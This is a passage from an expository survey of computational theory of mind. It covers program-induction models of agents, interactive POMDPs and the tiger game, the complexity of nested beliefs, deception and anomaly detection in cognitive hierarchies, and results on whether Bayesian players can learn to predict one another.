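In another test, ROTE observed an agent for 20 steps on one grid and then predicted its next ten steps on a different grid, without rewriting or reweighting the programs. It became less accurate but still beat the alternatives. A script such as "follow the wall clockwise" can carry over because it doesn't depend on a particular map.

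Scripts seem to suit purposeful agents less well. In a household simulator, ROTE predicted 54% of a robot's next actions when the language model could write any program, and 44% when every program had to move between a fixed set of internal states. With a different language model, the fixed-state programs did better, though the margins of error were wide. The researchers suggest that traditional inverse planning may be better for purposeful agents.

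No algorithm can always find the shortest program that fits a given record, so ROTE avoids most of the search by choosing the best of about thirty suggested programs. It also leaves out goals. A script in which the woman in the kitchen boils the kettle, fetches the milk and pours would predict most of her breakfasts, but not what she will do when the milk has run out. An observer who knows that she wants milky tea can guess that she will look for powdered milk or go to the shop.

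### What a benchmark score guarantees

By the bound for random sampling given earlier, a network's accuracy on 480 independent test walks is within about 6 percentage points of its accuracy on all walks of the same kind, with 95% confidence. The margin is wider for the pedestrians, because the 480 walks in each test came from only 15 people. This bound applies only to average accuracy on walks from the same source as the test.

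An approximation guarantee covers every input that meets its conditions. Dagum and Luby's sampling algorithm, for example, is reliable when there are few observations and no extreme probabilities, and an observer can check both before she trusts the answer. A benchmark score comes with no such conditions. Suppose a network is always wrong when the person being observed has a mistaken belief and always right otherwise. If 1% of the test cases involve mistaken beliefs, it will score 99%. In a household where someone keeps moving things around, half the cases might involve mistaken beliefs, and the network would be right half the time.

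Accuracy also ignores how confident the system was. If the woman wants tea, a system that gives tea a probability of 0.51 is as accurate as one that gives it 0.99, but a helper relying on the first should probably ask her before boiling water. Someone who needs reliable probabilities has to test them separately, for instance by checking whether goals given a probability of 0.8 are correct about 80% of the time.

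### What an observer can check afterwards

LIRAS and ROTE both produce a written model that a person can read and correct. For example, someone who finds a mistake in the code's rule about keys can fix it and run the inference again. The direct network has no such rule to inspect, although editing its belief estimates showed how little they affected its predictions.

An observer with a planning model can also use Bayes' rule to check the odds between any two combinations of goals, and she needs to plan for only those two, however many others there are. She can check a network's suggestions the same way. If she draws goals from the network's output and corrects each goal's weight for the probability of drawing it, as the open-ended version of Sequential Inverse Plan Search does with its proposals, the network's errors no longer distort the odds between the goals she has drawn.

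She can't tell from this whether a better goal is missing from the list. In one example from ROTE, the language model summarised a patrolling agent's path as random exploration. If every program on the list came from that summary, Bayes' rule would still give them probabilities that add up to 1, and one program might get a probability close to 1.

She can catch some of these cases by checking how well the best explanation predicts the actions. With ε at 0.1, the right program should predict about 18 out of 20 actions. If the top-ranked program predicts only 11, the right one is probably missing, no matter how high the top-ranked program's posterior is. The check fails when the missing explanation fits no better than the one she has. For example, if the woman is making the tea for a guest upstairs, she may do exactly what she would do if she wanted it herself.

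## What do beliefs about beliefs add to the cost?

The woman in the kitchen has so far made breakfast without thinking about anyone watching her. Other people act in order to be understood, like the driver who flashes his lights. To infer such a person's goal, an observer needs a model of him that contains a model of someone else.

Such models don't fit into the Bayesian networks behind the earlier complexity results. *Theories of Mind as Domain-Specific Languages of Thought* (2026) gives the example of Zoe, who wants to run into Ali. She meets him at a bar and concludes that he probably works nearby. The next day she picks a bar close to where she thinks he works. No single Bayesian network can represent her choice, because the choice depends on the result of her own inference. To explain her choice, an observer has to carry out her inference about Ali as one step of the inference about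 Zoe.

Language models don't yet offer an easy way around this. Researchers have tried to build recursive reasoning into them, but *A formal definition and meta-model for a machine theory of mind* (2026) says doing so is still a challenge because nobody can see how the models reach their answers.

### Two players and a tiger

A partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, is a standard model of an agent who can't see the state of the world directly. She assigns a probability to each state, updates it by Bayes' rule after each observation, and chooses actions to maximize her expected total reward. In a well-known example, a contestant faces two doors, with a tiger behind one and a prize behind the other. Her reward is 10 for opening the door to the prize, −100 for opening the door to the tiger, and −1 for listening. When she listens, she hears the tiger's growl from the correct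 side 85% of the time. On her last turn, she should open a door only if she is at least 90% sure where the tiger is. At 90%, the expected reward for opening a door is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 100 = −1, the same as for listening.

Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi (2005), in *A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings*, add a second player. The two players, Ann and Ben, each have their own rewards and hear their own growls. When either opens a door, the tiger's position for the next turn is random. The other player will probably hear the door creak, since this signal is 90% accurate. Ben's actions don't affect Ann's reward directly, but when he opens a door, everything she has heard becomes out of date. Ann therefore needs to predict when he will open one, which depends on where he thinks the tiger is.

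In an interactive POMDP, an agent's belief covers the state of the world and a model of the other agent. The model specifies what the other agent wants, what it can do and observe, and what it believes, which may include beliefs about the first agent. The first agent can't see the other agent's beliefs, and can change them only by doing something the other agent might notice.

Suppose Ann knows that Ben starts with no idea where the tiger is. She listens and hears a growl from the left and no creak. To update her belief, she first solves Ben's decision problem and concludes that he listened too. He will have heard a growl from one side, so his probability for "left" is now either 0.85 or 0.15. Combined with the tiger's two possible locations, this gives her four possibilities.

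| Tiger | Ben's probability for "left" | Before Ann counts her own growl | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 0.85 | 0.425 | 0.72 |
| Left | 0.15 | 0.075 | 0.13 |
| Right | 0.85 | 0.075 | 0.02 |
| Right | 0.15 | 0.425 | 0.13 |

To get the last column, Ann multiplies the first two rows by 0.85 and the other two by 0.15, then rescales. She is now 85% sure that the tiger is on the left, and about 75% sure that Ben thinks so too.

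Modelling Ben takes more work than treating him as random noise, but it gives better predictions. In a three-turn game where Ann starts with no idea what Ben believes, after one such turn she can predict with probability 0.97 that he will listen next. A fixed noise model would keep that probability at 0.8 throughout. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi find that modelling Ben raises Ann's expected reward when two or more turns remain, but makes no difference when only one does.

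### How the number of models grows

In this example, Ben has beliefs only about the tiger, so he is a level-0 reasoner. Ann is at level 1 because she has beliefs about level-0 models of Ben. A player with beliefs about level-1 opponents is at level 2, and so on.

A level-0 belief in the tiger game is a single probability, which has 11 possible values if we round it to the nearest tenth. Ann's level-1 belief gives a probability to each of the 22 combinations of a door and one of Ben's beliefs. If those probabilities are also in tenths, she has about 44 million possible beliefs. A level-2 Ben gives a probability to each combination of a door and one of Ann's beliefs, and the number of ways to do that in tenths has 73 digits. These counts are for a game with only two doors, in which each player already knows the other's rewards and how accurately the other hears.

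Without rounding, there are infinitely many beliefs at every level. Doshi and Gmytrasiewicz (2009), in *Monte Carlo Sampling Methods for Approximating Interactive POMDPs*, show that from level 2 upwards even writing a belief down is a problem. A level-1 belief is a pair of curves that can have any shape, and describing it may take any number of numbers, without limit. They prove that a level-2 belief in its general form must leave some of these curves without a probability, so a programmer has to restrict the shapes in advance.

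If neither player stops, Ann models Ben modelling Ann modelling Ben without end. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi compare this self-reference to the halting problem, which no program can solve in every case. They therefore limit the hierarchy to a finite level l and end the recursion with a level-0 model, which treats the other player as noise. If a player considers at most M models at each level, she must solve on the order of M^l POMDPs. With 100 models per level, that means 100 POMDPs at level 1, 10,000 at level 2 and a million at level 3.

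Solving even one of those POMDPs is already PSPACE-hard when the number of turns is limited, meaning it is at least as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. PSPACE includes every problem in NP and PP. With unlimited turns, no algorithm can solve every case.

*A formal model of interpersonal inference* (Moutoussis, Trujillo-Barreto and colleagues, 2014) observes that people seem to take only a few recursive steps in reasoning about each other's beliefs, and suggests that beliefs about character make up for some of the missing steps. Someone who thinks "a fair person will not exploit me" doesn't need to work out what the other person expects her to expect.

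### Sampling nested beliefs

Doshi and Gmytrasiewicz adapt the particle filter to nested beliefs. Each of Ann's particles contains a tiger position and a model of Ben. If Ben is at level 1 or above, his belief in that model is another set of particles. After Ann acts and hears something, the program solves Ben's decision problem for each particle and draws an action for him. It then splits the particle into one copy for each thing Ben might have heard and updates his belief in each copy, calling the same procedure one level down where necessary. Finally, it weights the copies by the probabilities of Ben's and Ann's observations and resamples to restore the original number of particles.

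On a Pentium IV, a particle filter with 1,000 particles took a third of a second for one update in the tiger game at level 1 and nearly 12 minutes at level 2. A method that divides the space of beliefs into a regular grid took 85 seconds and 77 minutes. The filter is much faster, but its running time still grows exponentially with depth, because at level 2 each of the 1,000 particles contains 1,000 more. If a third level multiplied the time by another thousand, one update would take eight days.

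Doshi and Gmytrasiewicz also prove a limit on how much expected reward a level-1 player can lose by using this method. The table compares this limit with the largest losses they observed in the tiger game. The last column gives the limit that holds for any player, however badly it plays.

| Turns | Particles | Largest observed loss | Proven limit | Limit for any player |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 5.6 | 64.7 | 209 |
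| 2 | 1,000 | 0 | 41.5 | 209 |
| 3 | 100 | 4.4 | 120.9 | 298 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 2.8 | 77.6 | 298 |

Nobody can earn more than 20 in two turns, so a proven limit of 41.5 rules out little beyond the worst outcomes. The method does far better in practice than the proof guarantees.

There is no useful limit on the program's error beyond level 1. At level 1 the program calculates Ben's belief exactly, but at level 2 it estimates his belief from samples, and a small error in that estimate can change the action it predicts. On the last turn, for example, Ben listens if his probability for "left" is 0.89 but opens the right-hand door if it is 0.91.

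### Merging models that act alike

The same threshold also reduces the computation Ann needs. On the last turn, Ben listens at every probability between 0.1 and 0.9, so Ann has no reason to distinguish 0.3 from 0.6. To predict what he does next, she can sort his infinitely many possible beliefs into three groups, one for each action. *Exploiting Model Equivalences for Solving Interactive Dynamic Influence Diagrams* (2014) uses this idea, known as behavioural equivalence. When several models predict exactly the same behaviour, the program keeps one and drops the others. This introduces no error, because Ben affects Ann's decision only through what he does.

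When more turns remain, Ann can merge two models of Ben only if they produce the same whole plan. A two-turn plan in the tiger game specifies a first action and then a second one for each of the six combinations of growl and creak that Ben might hear, so there are 3⁷ = 2,187 possible plans. For three turns there are about 3 × 10²⁰. Very few of these could be Ben's best plan, but the program has to solve his models to find out which ones produce the same plan. Merging therefore reduces only the later work of keeping track of the models.

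Merging suits a player who only needs to predict her opponent, but it may discard what an observer wants to know about the agent's goals, such as whether the woman is making the tea for herself or for her guest.

### Assuming that the other player sees everything

Hoang and Low (2013), in *Towards Practical Planning to Predict and Exploit Intentions*, simplify the model of the other agent more drastically. In their framework, I-POMDP Lite, Ann remains unsure of the state of the world, but she assumes that Ben can see it and that he thinks she can too, so she doesn't need to wonder what he believes about the tiger. She needs only one model of each player per level, instead of a separate model for each belief he might hold, and the computation needed to predict him grows only in proportion to the number of levels.

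Their first theorem says when this assumption is nearly right for a level-0 opponent. It compares the value of an action to Ben if he knows the true state with its value given what he actually believes. For some ε, the theorem requires that:

- Ben gives the true state a probability of at least 1 − ε
- every action in every state has one result with a probability of at least 1 − ε/2
- every action in every state leads to one particular observation with a probability of at least 1 − ε/2.

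The two values then differ by at most

ε × C × (highest reward − lowest reward) / (1 − φ)

where φ is the discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less, and C is a constant that the theorem doesn't specify. We can get a sense of scale from the tiger game, where the rewards span 110. With φ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01, the bound is 11 × C. Unless C is below 1, this is more than the prize is worth.

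The tiger game doesn't meet the theorem's conditions. With ε at 0.01, growls would have to be 99.5% predictable, but they are right only 85% of the time. Opening a door puts the tiger behind either door with equal probability, so the second condition holds only if ε is 1. The bound is then 1,100 × C, although the values of any two plans can differ by at most 1,100. The theorem also concerns values, while Ann needs to predict choices. A small error can easily reverse the ranking of two actions with nearly equal values, and Hoang and Low only conjecture that the predicted behaviour will be close to the real behaviour.

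In the tiger game, it would be far off to assume that Ben can see the tiger. If he could, he would collect the prize on every turn. Ann would therefore expect the tiger to move after every turn, and only the latest growl would tell her where it was. At 85% certainty, opening a door is worth −6.5 on average, so she would keep listening forever. Ben actually listens on most turns, so after two growls from the same side and no creaks, Ann could have been about 97% sure where the tiger was and opened the other door.

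The assumption works much better when agents can observe the state accurately. Hoang and Low tested it in a competitive game with ten states. In most of them, a player could narrow the state down to one or two possibilities from a single observation. They compared I-POMDP Lite with a full interactive POMDP, solved by the best approximate method they knew of. One opponent had only its own observations, as in the interactive POMDP, and the other saw everything, as in I-POMDP Lite. The table gives the average total reward.

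| Player | Opponent with limited sight | Opponent who sees everything | Planning time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interactive POMDP, planning 2 turns ahead | 13.3 | −37.9 | 177 s |
| I-POMDP Lite, 1 turn ahead | 15.2 | 15.2 | 0.02 s |
| I-POMDP Lite, 10 turns ahead | 17.4 | 24.7 | 24 s |

The interactive POMDP ran out of memory when it tried to plan three turns ahead. Hoang and Low think its short horizon explains why it did worse even against the opponent it modelled correctly. The horizon can't fully explain this, since I-POMDP Lite did at least as well planning only one turn ahead. The difference was larger against the other opponent. Overestimating what the opponent could see did little harm in this game, while underestimating it was disastrous.

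A second theorem bounds the total loss in proportion to the error in predicting the other agent's actions. The bound is loose in the tiger game, where an error of one percentage point allows a loss of about 980, although winning the prize on every turn forever is worth only 100.

### Why depth is cheap in logic

In *Parameterized Complexity of Theory of Mind Reasoning in Dynamic Epistemic Logic*, van de Pol, van Rooij and Szymanik (2018) proved that the depth of nesting isn't what makes reasoning about other minds difficult in their framework. In the different framework where M grows to M^l, that growth suggests that nesting itself is the source of the difficulty. Psychologists have suspected the same, and several studies found that people do markedly worse from about the fourth level of "she thinks that he thinks".

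Dynamic epistemic logic represents beliefs without probabilities. A model is a set of possible worlds. For each person, arrows lead from each world to the worlds that person considers possible there. Suppose Ann and Ben share a kitchen, and there is milk in some worlds but not in others. If Ben finishes the milk while Ann is out, the set of worlds and the arrows change. The problem is to work out whether a statement such as "Ann believes that Ben believes there is milk" is true after a list of such events. Van de Pol and her colleagues proved that this problem is PSPACE-complete, which means it is among the hardest problems that can be solved with a polynomial amount of memory. Limiting how deeply beliefs are nested in the statement doesn't make the problem tractable.

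Checking the statement by hand shows why. We first mark every world in which there is milk. Next we mark the worlds from which all Ben's arrows lead to marked worlds, because in those he believes there is milk. Then we do the same with Ann's arrows and the new marks. Each further level of belief takes one more pass through the worlds, so ten levels take ten passes.

The problem is hard because events can multiply the number of worlds. An event that could have gone two ways, as far as somebody knows, can double the number, and thirty such events can turn one world into over a billion. The problem is therefore fixed-parameter tractable when there are few events and each has few possible versions. Four events with three versions each multiply the number of worlds by at most 81, and the rest of the work is polynomial. Limiting only the number of versions isn't enough, since two versions per event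 already allow the doubling.

The results from the two frameworks conflict less than they seem to. In the logic, the arrows in the input already encode everyone's beliefs about everyone else's beliefs, to any depth, and no agent has to choose an action. An agent in an interactive POMDP has to predict others' choices, so she solves a decision problem for every model she considers at the level below. Deeper nesting takes much more computation because it multiplies the number of models. With one model per level, as in I-POMDP Lite, another level adds little computation here too. The POMDPs are PSPACE-hard even at level 0, without any nesting.

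If this is right, an observer can reduce computation more by considering fewer possible beliefs for the other agent at each level than by stopping one level earlier.

### When one player reasons further than the other

Cutting the hierarchy at a finite level leaves a player vulnerable to anyone who reasons one level deeper. In *(Mal)adaptive Mentalizing in the Cognitive Hierarchy, and Its Link to Paranoia*, a sender makes repeated offers to a receiver, who can accept or reject them. The level-0 receiver thinks the sender either makes random offers or is calculating and starts by offering nothing. She rejects offers strategically when facing a calculating sender, but accepts any offer from a random sender that is good enough for her.

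A level-1 sender can simulate the receiver's inference, so he imitates a random sender. Suppose she initially considers random and calculating senders equally likely, and expects a random sender to open with a non-zero offer 90% of the time and a calculating one 2% of the time. One small offer then makes her 98% sure that he is random, and she stops holding out for more. Her calculation is exact, but she reaches the wrong conclusion because she has no model of a sender who is modelling her, and more computing power wouldn't give her one.

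An agent can also make its behaviour less informative. In *A (Dis-)information Theory of Revealed and Unrevealed Preferences* (2023), Alon, Schulz and colleagues simulated buyers whose purchases could reveal their preferences to a seller. Both sides could reason about each other, and both sought only reward. Shrewd buyers reduced the mutual information between their preferences and their actions, which measures in bits how much the actions reveal about the preferences. Suspicious sellers learned to reinterpret the buyers' signals or ignore them.

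Suppose a buyer is equally likely to prefer apples or oranges, and a seller watches her purchases to learn which. If she buys her favourite 90% of the time, each purchase reveals 0.53 bits. If she buys it only 60% of the time, each purchase reveals 0.03 bits, and the seller needs about 18 times as many to learn the same amount. At 50%, he learns nothing however long he watches. Hiding her preference this way means eating more of the fruit she likes less, so we should expect her to do it only when she gains something by hiding it.

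A shallow reasoner may notice that something is wrong without understanding what. *ℵ-IPOMDP* (2024) proposes to limit deception in such hierarchies by detecting anomalies. In the offer game, a sender who offers little every time soon stops looking random. If a random sender's offers fall in the lower half of the range half the time, the chance of ten low offers in a row is about one in a thousand. This resembles the earlier check of how well the best explanation predicts the actions. A sender who knows about it can evade it by making a generous offer now and then, but he has to give something away to do so.

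Shallow reasoning about other people's beliefs sometimes protects a listener from being deceived. *A Dynamic Epistemic Logic with Lying and Theory of Mind Limitations* describes a speaker who lies about what she believes. A listener who can't take the speaker's perspective ignores that part of the message, so the lie doesn't give him a false idea of her beliefs.

Reasoning too deeply can also make a player lose. In rock, paper, scissors, suppose a naive player always chooses rock. A level-1 player expects this and chooses paper. A level-2 player expects paper and chooses scissors, so she loses to the naive player. She would do better to allow for opponents at several levels.

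Zhu, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *A Computable Game-Theoretic Framework for Multi-Agent Theory of Mind*, do this by estimating how deeply others reason. They assume that levels in a population follow a Poisson distribution, a standard distribution for counts, with an average of λ. The observer starts with an estimate a/b, where a larger b means more confidence. After m rounds in which the other player used levels k₁ to kₘ, the new estimate is

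λ = (a + k₁ + … + kₘ) / (b + m)

With a and b both at 2, the starting estimate is 1. If the other player then uses levels 2, 2 and 1, the estimate rises to 7/5 = 1.4. A level-2 player who expects only levels 0 and 1, in the proportions implied by the new estimate, expects rock with probability 42% and paper with probability 58%. Her best choice is now paper, which beats the naive player and ties with the level-1 player.

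In longer games, finding the best response to such a mixture is again a POMDP, which may be undecidable. Zhu and colleagues avoid this by calculating how good each action would be if the other player's level were known, then averaging over the levels. The number of decision problems to solve grows only in proportion to the number of levels. However, the player never acts just to find out how deeply the other one reasons, because the value of each action is calculated as if she will know this by the next turn anyway.

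Zhu and colleagues report no experiments, prove no limit on the error of this approximation, and don't claim that the estimates always settle down. Whether players who keep adjusting to each other can learn to predict one another is a separate question. The formula also requires knowing which level the other player used in each round, which his actions may not reveal. If every level responds to the one directly below, level 3 chooses rock, as level 0 does. Starting from an estimate of 1, a single rock lowers λ to 0.67 if the observer attributes it to a level-0 player and raises it to 1.67 if she attributes it to a level-3 player.

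## Can bounded agents learn to predict one another?

When Ann and Ben play the same game many times, each can use the other's past moves to predict the next one. If both do this, Ann is trying to learn how Ben behaves while Ben keeps changing his behaviour in response to what he learns about her.

*Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium* (Kalai and Lehrer, 1993) gives a condition under which players learn to predict one another. The players repeat a game forever, and each knows his own payoffs. Each starts with a prior over the others' strategies, updates it by Bayes' rule, and plays a best response to his beliefs. A strategy specifies what a player does after every possible sequence of moves, so it includes how he reacts to the other players. If every player's prior gives positive probability to the strategies the others are really using, a condition game theorists call a grain of truth,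 the players' predictions become accurate in time. Play also comes to resemble a Nash equilibrium, in which no player could do better by changing only his own strategy.

An example shows why a tiny grain is enough. Suppose Ben's strategy involves no randomness, and Ann's prior gives it a probability of one in a million. Each time Ben makes a move that Ann gave a probability of one half or less, Bayes' rule at least doubles the probability she gives his true strategy. His other moves never lower it, because his true strategy predicts every move with certainty. Twenty doublings would take it above 1, so Ben can surprise Ann in this way at most 19 times, however long they play. The argument assumes that Ann can do the updating, and it puts no limit on how late the surprises can come.

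Approaching equilibrium also depends on playing forever. In *A comment on 'Rational learning lead to nash equilibrium'*, Sandroni and Werlang show that the same condition doesn't guarantee even approximate equilibrium in long but finite games.

### Which beliefs contain a grain of truth?

In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players either cooperates or defects. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) describes a set of strategies for the repeated game. Each strategy cooperates until a certain round, or until the other player defects, and defects from then on. If Ann believes that Ben is using one of these strategies, her best response is to cooperate until he seems likely to defect soon, and then defect. This response is also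 in the set, so if both players reason this way, each player's beliefs contain a grain of truth. Eventually, they either both cooperate forever or both defect forever.

This no longer holds if we add "tit for tat", which cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move. Ann's best strategy may now be to defect once, see how Ben reacts, and return to cooperating if he is forgiving. That strategy isn't in the enlarged set. If Ben reasons as she does, his strategy isn't in the set either, so neither player's prior includes the strategy the other is using.

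Nachbar (1997) proved in *Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games* that this problem arises in many repeated games. His main example is matching pennies. Ann and Ben each turn a coin to heads or tails. Ben pays Ann 1 if the coins match, and Ann pays Ben 1 if they don't. In the only equilibrium, both choose heads or tails at random with equal probability in every round.

In a working version from 1996, each player believes that the other always plays heads, always plays tails, or chooses at random. Suppose Ann gives each of these a probability of 1/3, and Ben's first move is heads. She now gives "always heads" a probability of 2/3 and expects heads next with probability 5/6, so she plays heads. If he had started with tails, she would have played tails. Ann's best response is therefore to copy Ben's first move, and Ben's is to do the opposite of hers, but neither of these is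 one of the three strategies the players consider possible.

If both start with heads, Ann keeps playing heads and Ben plays tails from then on. After his second move, she has ruled out both "always heads" and "always tails", so she is certain that he is choosing at random. Any move is as good as any other against a random player, so she has no reason to change. She loses every round from the second on, but always expects to win half of the remaining rounds.

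### Why a larger class doesn't help

We could try to rescue Ann by letting her consider more strategies. Nachbar's argument against this starts from any strategy she might adopt that involves no randomness:

- Ben has a reply that beats it in every round, which is to work out what the strategy will do and play the opposite.
- Ann could break even on average just by choosing at random. If her strategy is a best response to her beliefs, she must therefore be so sure that Ben won't use this reply that she would never learn to predict it.
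- The reply is hardly more complicated than the strategy itself. A program for it needs only a few extra lines to reverse each move. Any class that treats the players alike and allows such trivial changes will contain the reply if it contains the strategy.

So either the class contains something Ann can't learn to predict, or her best response lies outside the class. Randomising doesn't help her, because if a random strategy is a best response, so is every non-random strategy it randomises over.

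Nachbar calls a class of strategies neutral if it meets a few conditions of this kind. For instance, the class can't depend on the payoffs, and for every random strategy it contains, it must also contain a non-random one whose moves the random one might happen to make. His theorem covers games in which players value future payoffs less than present ones and neither player has a weakly dominant strategy, meaning one that is never worse than any other. If the players are impatient enough, no beliefs let both of them learn to predict every strategy in a neutral class and also have a best response within that class. In matching pennies and rock-paper-scissors, this is true however patient they are.

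Limiting complexity is a natural way to define a neutral class. Suppose Ben's strategy could be any program of up to a thousand lines. Ann's best response has to exploit what she learns about which program he is using, and by the theorem, that response can't always fit into a thousand lines. Raising the limit makes the best response longer too. Two equally limited players therefore can't both treat every strategy the other could use as possible and respond optimally.

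Nachbar claims only that an open-minded prior can't guarantee successful prediction. Nachbar (2003) extended the theorem in *Beliefs in Repeated Games*, but Norman (2022) argues in *The Possibility of Bayesian Learning in Repeated Games* that its learning requirement is too strong. For play to approach equilibrium, players need to be able to learn only optimal play, not every strategy in the class. Norman finds that beliefs can meet this weaker requirement in an important class of games that includes coordination games, where both players gain by making matching choices. This result is encouraging for people who want to be understood, such as the driver flashing his lights.

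### Matching pennies for ice cream

Nachbar's players know each other's payoffs. Foster and Young (2001), in *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents*, consider players who don't, which is closer to inferring someone's goals. The players can have any priors and learn in any way, but only from observed moves.

Ann and Ben play a version of matching pennies once a day. Ben buys Ann an ice cream if both coins show heads and a milkshake if both show tails. If the coins differ, Ann buys Ben a coke when his coin shows tails and a bag of chips when it shows heads. Their tastes never change, but neither knows how much the other likes each treat.

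Suppose Ann is sure Ben will play tails, so she plays tails. If Ben is a good predictor, he expects this and plays heads, so her prediction is wrong. Every pair of definite moves has this problem, so if both are to predict well, at least one of them must intend to choose at random. But a perfectly rational player chooses at random only if both moves are worth exactly the same.

Suppose that buying Ann a treat is worth −1 to Ben, a coke 1 and chips 1.1, and that he expects Ann to play heads with probability p. Playing heads is then worth 1.1 − 2.1p to him and playing tails is worth 2p − 1. The two are equal only when p is 21/41, or about 0.5122, so he will certainly play heads if he predicts 0.51 and tails if he predicts 0.52.

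Ben's prediction can depend only on his initial beliefs and the moves so far. After ten days there are about a million possible sequences of moves, so he could be making at most about that many predictions. If his taste for chips is drawn at random from a continuous range, the probability that it exactly equals a value that would make him indifferent under one of those predictions is zero. The same is true on every other day, so Ben will almost surely never be indifferent.

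This simple argument assumes that the players care only about today's treat, but Foster and Young's theorem also covers players who plan ahead. It applies to two-player games in which one player's gain is the other's loss and every equilibrium gives some probability to each action, once small private differences in taste have been added. If both players are perfectly rational, then with probability 1 play doesn't come close to equilibrium and at least one player never learns to predict the other, meaning that the average squared error of the predictions doesn't shrink to zero. According to the published abstract, predictions are substantially wrong a positive fraction of the time.

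An outsider may still see a regular pattern in the same players' choices. In a learning rule called fictitious play, each player assumes the other plays heads with a fixed probability and estimates it from how often the other has played heads so far. When both players use this rule in matching pennies, the long-run frequency of heads for each approaches the equilibrium value of one half. An outsider could correctly report that Ben plays heads about half the time, even though Ben isn't choosing at random on any given day.

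The theorem also depends on perfect rationality. Suppose Ann and Ben instead follow the choice rule from inverse planning with β = 1, and Ann values winning at 1 and losing at −1. Ben's probability of playing heads now changes smoothly with what he expects from Ann, instead of jumping from 1 to 0 at 0.5122. If both play heads about 50.6% of the time, each can predict the other correctly while following the rule. Imperfectly rational players can therefore act on a consistent pair of predictions without a coincidence of probability zero, though this doesn't show that they would arrive at these probabilities by learning.

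### An oracle for questions about itself

Leike and colleagues constructed a large class of strategies that contains its own best responses. It includes every strategy that an ordinary program could carry out, plus strategies for programs that can consult a reflective oracle. This hypothetical device answers only whether a given program, on a given input, outputs 1 with a probability greater than p.

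The oracle has to answer yes if the probability is greater than p and no if it is smaller. If the probability equals p, the oracle may give either answer or choose at random. It has similar freedom when a program might run forever without an output. The programs it answers questions about may consult the oracle too.

The oracle can answer a program's queries about its own output without contradiction, even if the program then does the opposite. Suppose a program queries the oracle on whether the program will output 1 with probability greater than one half, and then does the reverse. If the oracle answers yes with probability q, the program outputs 1 with probability 1 − q. If q is more than one half, the program outputs 1 less than half the time, so the oracle should always have answered no. If q is less than one half, the oracle should always have answered yes. Only q = 1/2 is consistent,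 because the program then outputs 1 exactly half the time, and in that case the oracle may answer at random. The program is in effect playing matching pennies against the oracle, and q = 1/2 is the equilibrium.

A player can use the oracle to choose between two actions whose values lie between 0 and 1. She writes a program that outputs 1 with probability

(value of first action − value of second action + 1) / 2

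and asks whether this is more than one half. If the first action is better, the answer is yes, and if the second is better, the answer is no. If they are equally good, the answer may be random, but then either action is optimal. To calculate the values she has to predict the other players, who may be asking the oracle about her. That causes no infinite regress, because the oracle's answers to everyone are consistent with one another.

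A player's best response is therefore in the class, and every player can have a prior that gives some probability to every strategy in it. Nachbar's theorem seems not to apply to the class because the class isn't neutral. Leike and colleagues note that it typically doesn't contain the non-random versions of its optimal strategies, since avoiding a random answer would require a player to detect exact ties.

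The construction is also compatible with Foster and Young's theorem, which leaves out exceptions of probability zero. Players with computable tastes are among these exceptions, because there are only as many programs as whole numbers, so programs can calculate almost none of the tastes that nature might draw from a continuous range.

### What the players learn, and how slowly

If players know which game they are repeating, a grain of truth should be enough for them to approach equilibrium, as Kalai and Lehrer showed. In *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025) write that the 2016 paper, which two of them co-wrote, didn't formulate or prove this case entirely correctly, and they supply a proof.

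If the players don't know the game, a grain of truth isn't enough. Leike and colleagues describe two players of matching pennies who don't know what they are playing or that they have an opponent. Ann repeats the sequence heads, heads, tails, and Ben always plays heads, so Ann wins two thirds of the time. She could win every time by always playing heads, and Ben could win every time by learning her sequence and doing the opposite. But each has a prior that gives a very high probability to never being rewarded again if they depart from their routine. They therefore never try anything else and never find out that this is false.

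Thompson sampling provides the missing exploration. The player draws one hypothesis at random from her posterior, acts for a while as though it were true, and then draws another. Leike and colleagues prove that if everyone does this, then for any margin ε, the probability that each player is within ε of a best response approaches 1. The full proofs are in Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016). The players typically learn to predict only what happens in situations that come up, so they may remain wrong about how the others would react to moves that nobody makes.

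Neither result comes with a useful limit on computation. No program can calculate a reflective oracle's answers exactly, but the answers are limit-computable. This means a program can produce a series of guesses that eventually gets as close to the right answer as we like, although nobody can tell how close the current guess is. In the same sense, we can "solve" the question of whether a program ever finishes by running it and answering "no" until it stops, though we won't know whether any particular "no" is final.

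Leike and colleagues' algorithm looks for the oracle's answers by searching through tables of provisional ones. At stage k, a table lists an answer to each of the first k questions, rounded to a multiple of 1/2ᵏ. The algorithm runs the program in each question for k steps and checks that the table contradicts none of the results. If it can't extend a table consistently, it backtracks. At stage 10, there are already about 10³⁰ possible tables. Even NP-hard and PSPACE-hard problems are easier than this search, because a computer with enough time can solve them and halt with the answer.

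The construction therefore proves that mutual prediction is consistent, but nobody could run it. In practice, players can limit how deeply they nest beliefs about beliefs, but they lose the grain of truth if another player reasons further. Wyeth and colleagues have since used the same tools to describe an agent with consistent beliefs about its own future behaviour. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) proposes another framework for learning among several agents.

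### Predicting an agent who isn't reacting

An agent can be hard to predict even if it ignores the observer. Suppose a guard opens a gate for some badge numbers but not others. Each number is a message encrypted with a public key, which anyone can use to encrypt but not to decrypt. The guard decrypts it with a secret key and opens the gate if the message ends in 1. However long an observer watches him, she learns nothing she couldn't learn by encrypting her own messages, since she knows how each of those ends. If these examples were enough for her to predict the guard reliably, she could also read the last digit of other people's encrypted messages.

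*Cryptographic Limitations on Learning Boolean Formulae and Finite Automata* (Kearns and Valiant, 1994) shows that some very simple agents can't be learned efficiently from examples, assuming that certain well-known encryption systems are secure. These agents are finite automata, machines with a fixed number of internal states in which the current state and the new input determine the next state. An efficient method for learning all small automata from examples would break those encryption systems. The result holds whatever form the observer's predictions take, so it also applies to observers that use neural networks.

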